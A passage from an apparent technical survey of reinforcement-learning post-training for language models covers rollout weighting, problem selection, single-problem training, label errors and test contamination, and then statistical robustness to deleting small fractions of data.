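(1/τ) × exp(s/τ) / (1 + sum of exp(s/τ) over all failed rollouts in the group)

where τ is a constant, 0.5 in their main experiments. The weight can never exceed 1/τ, or 2. The formula for correct rollouts is the same with the sign of s reversed. Before any step, a lone success among eight has a weight of 1 and each failure has 0.25, so the success holds 36 percent of the total instead of 50. REAL thus spreads the signal within a group and also limits extreme weights.

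With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, REAL averaged 52.6 percent on six maths tests, compared with 43.1 for GRPO and 45.9 for DAPO. With 7 billion parameters, it scored 63.2, compared with 59.2 and 57.0. However, REAL also compares rollouts with a fixed reference score of zero, which gives even uniform groups a gradient. Without this reference, the smaller model still scored 51.4, so most of the gain must have come from elsewhere. The bound on weights may not explain it either, because GSPO, a GRPO variant that clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens, scored 51.9 with the smaller model and 61.5 with the larger one.

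### Replacing groups that have no signal

*DAPO*'s remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full of mixed ones. Adding it to a system that already had several other improvements raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent. If 20 percent of groups are mixed, filling a batch takes about five times as many rollouts. *DAPO* reports that total training time still hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps. However, Liu and colleagues found that dynamic sampling made their tool-calling runs much slower.

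Dynamic sampling spreads the signal in each step over more problems. It biases training towards a narrow band of medium difficulty, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) notes, but so does plain GRPO, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards had no policy gradient anyway. Reinforce-Ada instead samples more rollouts for problems that have not yet given a signal, which spreads training over a wider range of difficulty. At a success rate of 1 percent, for example, 64 rollouts would include both successes and failures 47 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for eight rollouts.

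*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps. Its explanation is that the method may remove all the correct answers to a problem and keep only the worse ones. DAPO discards whole groups of answers, so this criticism seems to apply to a different procedure.

Trainers can save compute by predicting which problems will give mixed groups before sampling any rollouts. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small model to predict each problem's difficulty. The method performed about as well as dynamic sampling with up to 69 percent fewer rollouts and in 28 to 47 percent less time. If the predictions are accurate, the method spreads the signal within a batch much as dynamic sampling does.

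Liu and colleagues used a simpler rule. They temporarily skipped any problem whose rollouts were all correct in one pass through the data, because they would probably all be correct in the next pass too. For most of training, the chance of this was above 80 percent in one of their settings and above 90 percent in the other. They also sampled many rollouts for each remaining problem but trained only on a subset with the greatest contrast in rewards, a technique from *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025). Together, the two changes made training 1.7 times as fast for single requests and 2.6 times as fast for longer conversations. Although skipping solved problems spreads the signal within a batch, discarding rollouts concentrates it. For example, if a group has one success and the trainer keeps two rollouts, the success and a single failure determine the whole update for that problem.

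Reusing good problems concentrates the training signal further. In *Prompt replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) saved problems that the model solved about half the time and mixed them into later batches with new rollouts. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training at first, but then it levelled off and ordinary training caught up. They attribute the plateau to settings that reused the problems too aggressively.

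### Choosing problems by the direction of their gradients

A success rate of 50 percent can also come from a broken reward. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the rewards for half of their training problems with coin flips. These problems nearly always give mixed groups, but their rewards are unrelated to the answers. When the researchers selected the problems with success rates closest to 50 percent, 82 percent of the first selection had coin-flip rewards. After 100 steps, the model averaged 15.2 percent on later maths competitions, compared with 37.2 percent when it trained on random problems.

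GradAlign instead ranks problems by the cosine similarity between their GRPO gradients and the average gradient on a small, trusted validation set. This resembles LESS, but GradAlign samples new rollouts and recomputes the scores in each round of training, because the gradients change as the model trains. In the coin-flip experiment, only 18 percent of the problems GradAlign first selected were corrupted, and the model scored 44.4.

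In a second experiment, only 12 percent of the pool came from the target task, an arithmetic game. GradAlign's first selection consisted almost entirely of problems from the game, and the model scored 34.0 percent on it after 50 steps, compared with 10.4 percent for random selection. On a large collection of problems from the web, GradAlign's advantage was much smaller, averaging 47.1 compared with 45.0. GradAlign is designed to concentrate training on fewer problems, and these will be the wrong ones if the validation set does not represent the intended task. Calculating its scores also increases computation by about 65 percent.

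The choice of problems seems to matter much less when the pool is already good. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, trained small models on 2 percent of two maths datasets. On the larger dataset, which has 1,389 problems, training on 28 random ones raised one model's average score from 19.9 to 39.2 percent, while training on the full set raised it to 40.1. Their method, which selects problems by how strongly the question affects the model's answer, also reached 40.1 with 28 problems. On the smaller dataset, training on seven problems chosen this way gave slightly worse results than training on seven random ones.

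### Filtering rollouts by influence

Developers can also apply attribution to individual rollouts. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) does this for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing rollouts within a group. The paper's method, I-PPO, scores each rollout by the product of its gradient and the average gradient on a validation set of worked solutions. It concentrates the training signal by discarding rollouts with negative scores and weighting the rest in proportion to their scores.

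I-PPO was significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of 45 comparisons across five models. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 55.7 percent with ordinary PPO and 68.3 percent with I-PPO. Discarding half of the rollouts at random gave worse results than I-PPO, as did keeping the filter but weighting the remaining rollouts equally. Part of the gain over PPO may come from the worked solutions, which give I-PPO information about good reasoning that ordinary PPO does not get from its rewards.

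The filter may also remove some rollouts that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Among rollouts with correct final answers, Shu and colleagues found flaws such as wrong intermediate steps more often in those with negative scores. The share of rollouts with negative scores grew during training, so I-PPO trained on fewer and fewer rollouts and stopped when none had a positive score.

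## Reinforcement learning on a single training problem

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had built for mathematics, on a single problem, and matched the results of training on 1,209 problems. The model kept improving for about 2,000 steps, much longer than might be expected, because GRPO learns from a problem only while the model's answers to it include both successes and failures. But most of the gain on their main test came from learning to give answers in a usable form, and a later experiment on newer models produced hardly any gain.

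### The sail and the circle

One of the two problems they studied most closely is about wind pressure on a sail. The pressure P is proportional to the sail's area A times the cube of the wind speed V, so P = k × A × V³. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts a pressure of 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the model must find the speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The first case gives k = 4 / (2 × 512) = 1/256. The second then gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7. The dataset's answer is 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

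Before training, the model could already do nearly all of this, and its answers varied mainly in the final cube root. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 in 57.8 percent of cases and 12.8, the answer counted as correct, in 6.3 percent. At that success rate, a group of eight rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers about 41 percent of the time. Each batch held 128 copies of the problem, so about 50 groups per step had a training signal at the start. The model solved the other problem, about a circle through three points, in 21.9 percent of attempts.

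Wang and colleagues found these problems with a variance score. They first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy s on each problem in every epoch. A problem's score is

v = variance of (s₁, s₂, …, s_E)

where E is the number of epochs. Problems that the model always or never solves score zero, while one that it learns to solve during the run scores high. The sail problem ranked first and the circle problem thirteenth. This selection needs a run on the full dataset, and the researchers note that training on one problem doesn't save computation anyway.

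| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Circle | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Sail and circle | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| All 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

These scores come from whichever saved checkpoint had the best average on the six tests. In some comparisons the researchers instead took the best checkpoint for each test, which gives MATH500 scores of 74.0 for the sail problem, 74.4 for the circle problem and 75.2 for the full set. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores somewhat inflates all of these figures. MATH500 has 500 questions, so a score near 74 has a standard error of about two points, and the differences between the last four rows of the table mean little.

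### Learning after the problem is solved

Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, the average score on the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

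If every rollout were correct, GRPO would give the model nothing to learn from. But the training objective also included an entropy loss, which pushes the model to spread its probability over more possible next tokens. This keeps the answers varied, so the model occasionally makes a mistake. At an accuracy of 99.5 percent, about five of the 128 groups in a batch would still contain a failure, and a lone failure in a group has a large negative advantage. Without the entropy loss, scores improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem, once solved, works as a check on exploration because it penalises any new way of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

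The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, its solutions to that problem began to deteriorate. By step 1,860, when it had attempted the problem about 1.9 million times (1,024 rollouts per step), its solutions mixed the correct calculation with long stretches of gibberish in several languages. But its answers to test questions were still readable, and it scored 74 percent on MATH500.

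The benefit also extended beyond maths. Training on the circle problem raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0 to 55.8 percent, while training on all 1,209 maths problems lowered it to 42.2 percent.

### Almost any problem will do

Wang and colleagues separately tried fourteen problems from the top, middle and bottom of the variance ranking, and all but two raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The problem ranked last of 1,209 raised it by 36.2 points, more than any other except the sail and circle problems. The variance score therefore predicted poorly which single problems would work.

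The two exceptions were problems for which the model almost never produced the rewarded answer. One, about folding a sheet of paper, has the wrong answer in the dataset (4/5 instead of 2/3). The other, a probability question, was too hard for the model. Training on them raised the score by 18.0 and 9.0 points, respectively.

So one problem was enough, but no particular problem was needed, provided that the model could sometimes earn a reward on it.

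The subject of the training problem also did not determine what the model got better at. After training on one number theory problem, the model scored 66.1 percent on the number theory questions in MATH500, but it scored 82.3 percent on them after training on a precalculus problem instead. If the model were learning the content of its one problem, the number theory problem should have led to the higher score.

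### How much of the gain is format

The automatic checker looks for a final answer inside a LaTeX box, and the untrained model produced one in only about 60 percent of its responses to MATH500. To measure how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any answer the checker could read, correct or not. Training on the full dataset with this format reward raised the MATH500 score from 36.0 to 65.0, and training on the sail problem alone raised it to 65.4.

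Wang and colleagues therefore attribute only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained by training on one problem, or 23 percent, to something beyond format correction. Averaged over the six tests, the figure is 7.0 of 18.1 points, or 39 percent. The same correction applies to training on all 1,209 problems, because the final scores were nearly equal.

"Format" here includes more than putting an answer in a box. Even when another language model looked for a correct answer anywhere in the response, the untrained model scored only 35.8 percent. About 40 percent of its responses to MATH500 got stuck in repetition, so training probably taught it, in part, to finish its responses.

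The choice of problem matters more for the gain beyond format. Of the twelve successful problems, six brought the model above 70 percent, but four left it between 64 and 66, about the same as the format reward alone. Training on a shortened version of the sail problem, which asked only for the cube root of 2,048, also brought the model to just 65.4 percent. The cube root was the step the model most often got wrong, but practice on that step can't explain what the full problem added. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer solution let the model explore more ways of reasoning.

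### What happens when the label is wrong

Wang and colleagues also trained on the sail problem with different answers marked as correct. They report the best MATH500 score from each run.

| Answer that earned the reward | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the dataset's label | 74.8 |
| 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4 |
| None: no reward signal, entropy loss kept | 65.4 |
| An absurd six- or seven-digit number | 64.4 |
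| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave | 57.0 |

Training with the correct label, 12.7, or the slightly wrong one, 12.8, made no clear difference. The model reached both answers by the same sound reasoning, but with sloppy rounding when it got 12.8, so training rewarded much the same solutions with either label.

Training with the absurd number as the target answer did less harm than training with 4. The model never produced the absurd number, so that run was equivalent to one with no reward. The model could reach 4 and learned to do so reliably, which reinforced whatever faulty reasoning led there. The score after training with 4 was 8 points below the run with no reward, but still 21 points higher than before training, presumably because the model still learned to finish and box its answers.

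The damage from a wrong label thus depends on how often the model already makes that mistake. This may be why large datasets tolerate random errors so well. When Wang and colleagues gave 60 percent of the 1,209 problems random wrong answers, the MATH500 score fell only from 73.6 to 71.8. The model would rarely have given most of those answers, so the main effect would have been to remove those problems from the training signal. At 90 percent the score fell to 67.8, below the 72.8 from training on the sail problem alone, although about 120 problems still had correct labels. Systematic errors that match the model's own would probably do more harm than the same number of random ones.

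The gain without any reward is harder to interpret. Training on the sail problem with only the entropy loss raised the score from 36.0 to 63.4 within 20 steps, but the score then fell to zero as the outputs became random. The researchers suspect that the early rise was another case of format correction. They also credit the entropy loss for the gains from the two problems that almost never earned a reward. But those runs reached only 54.0 and 45.0, well below 63.4, so the effect must also depend on the problem.

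### Weaker results on other models

The largest gains came from Qwen models without instruction tuning. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of the same maths model on the sail problem alone raised its MATH500 score from 51.0 to 79.2, while training on the full dataset raised it to 78.6. The average across six tests rose to 40.2 with the one problem and 42.8 with the full dataset.

Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score only from 40.8 to 45.8. Training on the full dataset raised it to 43.2, so the single problem matched the full dataset mainly because neither helped much. Nearly all the runs began to deteriorate before step 200. Ten steps of training with entropy loss and no reward gave 47.8, so there is little evidence that this model learned anything from the reward that helped on MATH500.

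Training on one problem was clearly less effective than training on the full dataset for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long chains of reasoning from a stronger model. Its average across six tests rose from 37.4 to 44.3 with the sail problem, 47.9 with sixteen problems and 49.1 with the full dataset. Performance began to fall after about 100 steps on one problem, whereas runs with four or sixteen problems kept improving for longer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model without the extra maths training, showed a similar gap, averaging 15.0 after training on one problem, 21.0 after sixteen and 22.0 after the full dataset.

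### Leaked test questions

Some of the gain might come from test questions the model had seen in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 percent of the questions, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a test published after the Qwen model was released, Qwen reproduced none. Its pretraining data evidently included many of the MATH-500 questions, and perhaps their solutions.

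Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They concluded that contamination was the main reason meaningless rewards had seemed to work on MATH-500.

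Contamination is unlikely to account for all of the gain from a single problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37 percent of the questions in Minerva Math, a set of university science problems, yet its score there rose from 11.0 to 27.9 after training on the sail problem. Format correction could explain much of this gain. But Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the sail problem with each reward, and it scored 29.8 with the ordinary reward and 22.1 with the format reward. If the smaller model had seen as little of Minerva Math as the larger one, neither leaked questions nor format correction explains that difference of nearly 8 points.

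### Gains from random rewards

The contamination dispute began with the finding that random rewards can improve a model's math scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other experiments in which random rewards did not consistently improve even Qwen.

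Clipping might explain how a random reward can push a model in a consistent direction. It allows only upward pushes on a token's probability once that probability falls below 0.8 times its value at sampling, and only downward pushes once it rises above 1.2 times that value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward effect remains. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already does most confidently. Wu and colleagues think they strengthen memorised answers, while the researchers who first reported the effect think they strengthen a habit of reasoning in computer code. Others calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

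*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by locating layers that appear to switch the model towards recalling answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answers it correctly only after training, which assumes part of what the paper tries to show.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that neither contamination nor the training algorithm was a complete explanation. They tested two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, on synthetic arithmetic problems. Both checkpoints trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, so only the model differed. On rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. On rollouts from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points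 on average and the earlier one gained 2.9.

The runs varied greatly by chance, which the averages don't show. With the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the best of the later checkpoint's 16 runs went from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, while the other fifteen must have gained only about 0.4 points each on average. Random rewards can evidently uncover an ability in the model, but not reliably.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens, and the reward contained no information about correctness. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent. Since some runs improved greatly with only the instruction, it is less surprising that one ordinary problem with a real reward can also produce a large improvement.

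The reward still matters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 8 points higher with correct rewards than with random ones, and the smaller model scored about 9 points higher when trained with the dataset's label for the sail problem than with no reward.

### Drawing out an ability the model already had

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model could already reason and that training on one problem made it reason more consistently. A single problem adds almost no knowledge of mathematics, so most of what the model used on the test must have come from elsewhere.

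The best evidence for this comes from prompting the models without training them. When the researchers put the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.4 on MATH500, a gain of 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 from training on the problem. The smaller model gained 23.0 points from the example in the prompt, compared with 36.8 from training. Four official examples from Qwen's developers helped both models much less.

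Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the smaller model scored 73.4 on MATH500 and averaged 35.6 on the six tests, almost exactly what the base model reached after training on the circle problem alone. Training the instruction-tuned version further on the sail problem added only 1.2 points on MATH500.

Studies of how reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters are consistent with this. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that the changes lie mostly along a single direction and progress almost in a straight line. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, extrapolating from the first 15 to 20 percent of a training run matched or beat the results of the full run. If a large dataset mainly pushes the model in one direction, a single problem might push it the same way. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that a model can do well on the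 test while its rewards on the training problems stay low, so it doesn't need to master those problems to benefit from them. Neither finding proves that the model had the ability before training, since a small change in parameters could also create a new ability.

Reinforcement learning can also go further than this. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. This suggests that the model really improved at long calculations, but the training used 700 problems, so it's unclear whether one would have been enough.

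The explanations based on existing ability, format and contamination overlap, because all three could apply to a model that has memorised a solution but fails to finish writing it. Format accounts for most of the gain on MATH500, and contamination probably inflates the scores on that test. Existing ability fits the rest of the evidence best, including the weak results on Llama.

### One example with a teacher

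A model can learn more from a single example when a stronger model gives feedback on every token. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model provides its next-token probabilities at each point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns from wrong answers as well as right ones and needs no answer key.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way on one maths problem. After 300 steps, its average on three tests had risen from 59.1 to 68.5, compared with 69.8 after training on about 17,000 problems, so the single problem produced 87 percent of the full gain. By step 1,000, that share had fallen to 72 percent because only the full dataset had kept improving the model. The method also worked for programming,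 instruction following and using software tools.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues looked at the states the student reached, where a state is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. They sorted the states from the full-data run into 200 clusters according to the teacher's internal representations. In 300 steps, rollouts from the single problem reached 71.5 percent of these clusters. Sixteen problems chosen to differ in meaning reached 98.9 percent and matched the full dataset's accuracy. Sixteen problems with similar meanings did much worse, so variety mattered as well as number. This measure of coverage is rough because it counts a cluster as covered however rarely the student visits it.

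Training on a problem the student never solved worked as well as training on one it always solved. Even prompts without a problem, such as an empty message followed by the marker that opens the model's reasoning, brought the student within about a point of the result with real maths problems. Over 1,000 steps on the same maths problem, distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as GRPO, because the answers in each GRPO group soon nearly all agreed.

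Calling the data "one example" is misleading because each step used 64 rollouts, which gave the student tens of thousands of separate corrections from a teacher model that had already had the training the student lacked. The teacher supplied the information, while the problem mostly served to start the student writing.

### Rotating among sixteen problems

With reinforcement learning alone, a small set of problems works more reliably than one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, call their method DoPR. It uses one problem per step but changes which one. The method samples a single answer to each problem in a batch, then picks the problem with the highest score:

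score = recent variation in the problem's rewards + exploration bonus

The bonus favours problems that have rarely been used in training and that the model is uncertain about. Only the chosen problem gets a full group of rollouts. With 16 problems per batch and eight rollouts per group, each step takes 8 + 15 = 23 rollouts instead of 128.

With a pool of just 16 problems, DoPR brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average of 49.6 on six tests, the same as ordinary GRPO on all 1,209. Training on one fixed problem reached 43.5. That run left out the entropy loss, which puts it at a disadvantage, since Wang and colleagues found that the loss added 4 points on MATH500. The results at different rollout budgets show where a single problem falls behind:

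| Method | Average after 10,000 rollouts | Average after 250,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on all problems | 35.2 | 49.6 |
| One fixed problem | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| DoPR | 46.1 | 49.4 |

Training on the single problem worked better than training on the full dataset at first, but its gains then nearly stopped. DoPR's advantage was also mostly speed. Ordinary GRPO on 16 problems eventually reached 48.4, and DoPR without its scoring rule reached 49.0. With eight problems, both methods scored 44.0 or less, so the minimum number of problems needed for this model and these tests seems to be between eight and 16.

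Zhang and colleagues also prove that the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired improvement. But the proof assumes that each step's gradient equals, on average, the gradient for the whole task. Repeating the same few problems at every step doesn't guarantee this, so the theorem doesn't explain why sixteen problems are enough.

### Newer models gain much less

In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried single-problem training on three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer family of instruction-tuned models that handle both text and images. They chose each problem because the model solved it on some attempts and failed on others, and because its answers varied. The average score on four maths tests changed by −0.04 points for the model with 2 billion parameters, +0.22 for 4 billion and +0.93 for 8 billion. Training the largest model on a randomly chosen problem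 instead raised its average by 0.08 points.

Training on more problems did not help much either. Training the largest model on all 28 candidate problems together added 0.85 points, and training it on three problems in sequence, each chosen after the previous stage, added 1.79. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse at the problem it was trained on, solving it in five of 16 attempts before training and in one afterwards.

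These models had less to gain from format correction because they already scored between 72.6 and 85.8 on MATH500, at or above the level that Wang and colleagues' small model reached after training. The runs also used far fewer rollouts. At 16 rollouts per step, 500 steps on the largest model took 8,000 rollouts, fewer than Wang and colleagues used in eight steps. The small number of rollouts is unlikely to be the whole reason, though, because 5,000 rollouts on one problem raised the average score of Zhang and colleagues' older model from 15.0 to 37.5.

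## Fragility: when removing a few examples changes the result

The single-problem experiments tested whether a few examples are enough, while deletion experiments test whether a few are necessary. A result is fragile if deleting a very small part of the data can reverse it, even if it has to be exactly the right part. The main method for finding such deletions comes from statistics and economics, and AI researchers have since applied it to rankings of language models.

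### The worst possible deletion

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked how much a conclusion could change if someone deleted at most a fraction α of the data. They named the largest possible change the maximum influence perturbation:

maximum of φ(data without S) − φ(all data), over every set S of at most α × N data points

N is the number of data points, and φ is the quantity the conclusion is based on, with its sign chosen so that an increase counts against the conclusion.

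The choice of φ depends on what counts as a reversal. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 5 with a standard error of 2, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9. To change the sign, a deletion must lower the estimate by 5. To make the effect statistically insignificant, it only has to lower the bottom of the interval by 1.1. To produce a significant effect in the opposite direction, it must lower the top by 8.9.

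An exact answer would require repeating the analysis for every possible subset. With 400 data points and four deletions, there are about a billion subsets, which would take 33 years at one second each. Checking 16 deletions from 16,500 points would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

Broderick and colleagues avoid the search by treating the effects of separate deletions as if they added up. They fit the model once to all the data and use the influence formula to estimate how much φ would change without each point. If the effects add up, the worst set of ten points is the ten with the largest effects, so they only need to sort the points and sum the top ten effects. To find the smallest damaging set, they go down the sorted list until the sum is large enough to reverse the conclusion. They then delete those points and refit the model.

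The refit makes a positive finding conclusive. If the conclusion changes, the result is fragile, however rough the approximation that picked the points.

### One household in 16,561

A randomised trial in Mexico gave some communities better access to microcredit, or small loans. Among 16,561 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. According to the influence scores, deleting one household would raise the estimate by 4.95. When Broderick and colleagues deleted it, the estimate rose to 0.40, almost exactly as predicted. The standard error also fell to 3.19, so this one household accounted for about 70 percent of the estimate's variance.

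The change of sign means little by itself, because the original estimate was indistinguishable from zero. But deleting 14 households produced a significant loss, and deleting a different 15 produced a significant gain of 7.03 dollars. The table shows how many deletions produced each change, and their share of the data, for this trial and other studies that Broderick and colleagues examined.

| Study and outcome | Estimate (standard error) | Change of sign | Change of significance | Significant opposite result |
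|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Microcredit in Mongolia, profit | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 38 (4.0%) |
| Medicaid in Oregon, days without impairment | 0.38 (0.16) | 74 (0.3%) | 11 (0.05%) | 147 (0.7%) |
| Medicaid in Oregon, not depressed | 0.023 (0.007) | 123 (0.5%) | 43 (0.2%) | 225 (1.0%) |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, poor households | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.6%) | 435 (4.1%) | 986 (9.4%) |
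| Cash transfers in Mexico, their better-off neighbours | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.7%) | 3 (0.07%) | not confirmed |

In the Oregon study, a lottery decided which low-income adults could sign up for Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. Most of the study's p-values were well below 0.01, but for most health outcomes, deleting less than 1 percent of the people surveyed produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

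A result can lose statistical significance without a large change in the estimate. Removing 11 people from the data made the effect on days without impairment insignificant, but lowered the estimate only from 0.38 to 0.31. This moved it from 2.35 to 1.90 standard errors from zero, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. Changing the estimate's sign required removing 74 people.

The cash-transfer study shows that removing extreme values doesn't solve the problem. The original analysis had already excluded better-off households with very high consumption, but deleting three more households still made the effect on the better-off group insignificant. The effect on poor households, where the exclusion didn't apply, was much more robust.

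### Why a precise result can be fragile

Standard errors measure how much an estimate would vary if researchers drew new random samples, and they shrink as the sample grows. The change caused by deleting a fixed share of the data does not shrink this way. Suppose a programme raises people's income by 2 dollars on average, but individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. In a sample of a million people, the standard error is 0.10 dollars, so the average is 20 standard errors from zero. The 1 percent of people with the largest gains are, on average, about 267 dollars above the overall average. Without them, the overall average falls by about 2.7 dollars and becomes negative.

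| People | Average gain | Standard errors from zero | Average without the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | −0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 20 | −0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 200 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 15 | 1.5 | about 12.5 |

A hundred times more data makes the estimate of the small effect much more certain but no less fragile. The estimate in the last row is too noisy to be significant, yet deleting 1 percent of the data barely changes it.

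Broderick and colleagues express this as a condition. Let Δ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion (the signal), and let σ be the standard error times the square root of N (the noise). By their approximation, a result is fragile if

Δ / σ ≤ T

where T depends on the fraction deleted and on the shape of the distribution of influence scores. For 1 percent deletions, T is about 0.027 if the scores follow a bell curve, and it can never exceed 0.1. The ratio is roughly 0.07 for the effect of cash transfers on poor households, 0.02 for the effect of Medicaid on depression, and 0.006 for profit in the Mexican microcredit trial, which matches their order in the table.

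Outliers make a result more fragile mainly by increasing σ, which also raises the standard error. But a dataset without outliers can be just as fragile if the effect is small compared with the variation between people. In large samples, a finding of no significant effect is always fragile, because a tiny shift is enough to make it significant.

Can we learn anything from fragility beyond the size of a study's effect? Nothing is wrong with the data in the income example, and random sampling wouldn't leave out exactly the 10,000 biggest winners. Broderick and colleagues reply that real samples differ from the populations policymakers care about in ways that aren't random. Some people can't be found or refuse to answer, and conditions change between a study and a decision. They recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding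 them.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) argues that a rule based on changes of sign or significance can flag stable effects and miss real problems. It proposes testing whether the most influential set has more influence than ordinary sampling variation would produce. Such a test could distinguish a small effect in ordinary data from an estimate that depends on a few unusual data points. The Mexican estimate, where one household supplied 70 percent of the variance, looks more like the latter.

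### Outliers that hide each other

In the earlier regression, adding up separate effects badly underestimated the effect of deleting an outlier and its exact copy, and the same can happen when the outliers differ. Take 998 points at x = 1, y = −1, and add two outliers, one at x = 100, y = 100 and the other at x = 90, y = 90. Then fit a line through the origin:

| Points deleted | Slope |
|---|---|
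| None | 0.90 |
| Outlier at 100 | 0.78 |
| Outlier at 90 | 0.82 |
| Both, predicted by adding the two separate effects | 0.70 |
| Both, refitted | −1.00 |

Either outlier alone is enough to keep the slope positive, so deleting just one changes little and makes both look fairly harmless. Statisticians call this masking. The sum of their individual effects predicts that the slope will stay positive after both are deleted, but it becomes negative. The outliers still rank first and second by individual effect, so an analyst who deletes the top two and refits will discover the reversal.

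A greedy method deletes the most influential point, refits, recalculates all the scores, and repeats. Once the outlier at 100 is gone, it no longer masks the one at 90, and the method correctly calculates that deleting this second outlier would change the slope from 0.78 to −1.

Sometimes the ranking is wrong as well, and then refitting doesn't help. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) built simple regressions in which deleting at most 1 percent of the points would change the sign of the slope, and checked whether each method could find such a deletion. In one, 1,000 points had a downward trend, but ten points far to the right pulled the slope up to 0.52. Without the ten, the slope was −0.99. Greedy methods chose exactly those ten, but methods that add up separate effects chose some of the ten and some ordinary points, which left the slope positive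 after the refit.

The first-order influence score can miss even a single outlier. When Huang and colleagues placed one point at x = y = 1,000,000, the fitted line passed almost exactly through it. Its residual was close to zero, so it scored lower than an ordinary point, although deleting it would have changed the slope from about 1 to about −1. The greedy method based on these scores also failed, because it could delete only one point and chose the wrong one. Calculating the exact effect of each deletion solved the problem.

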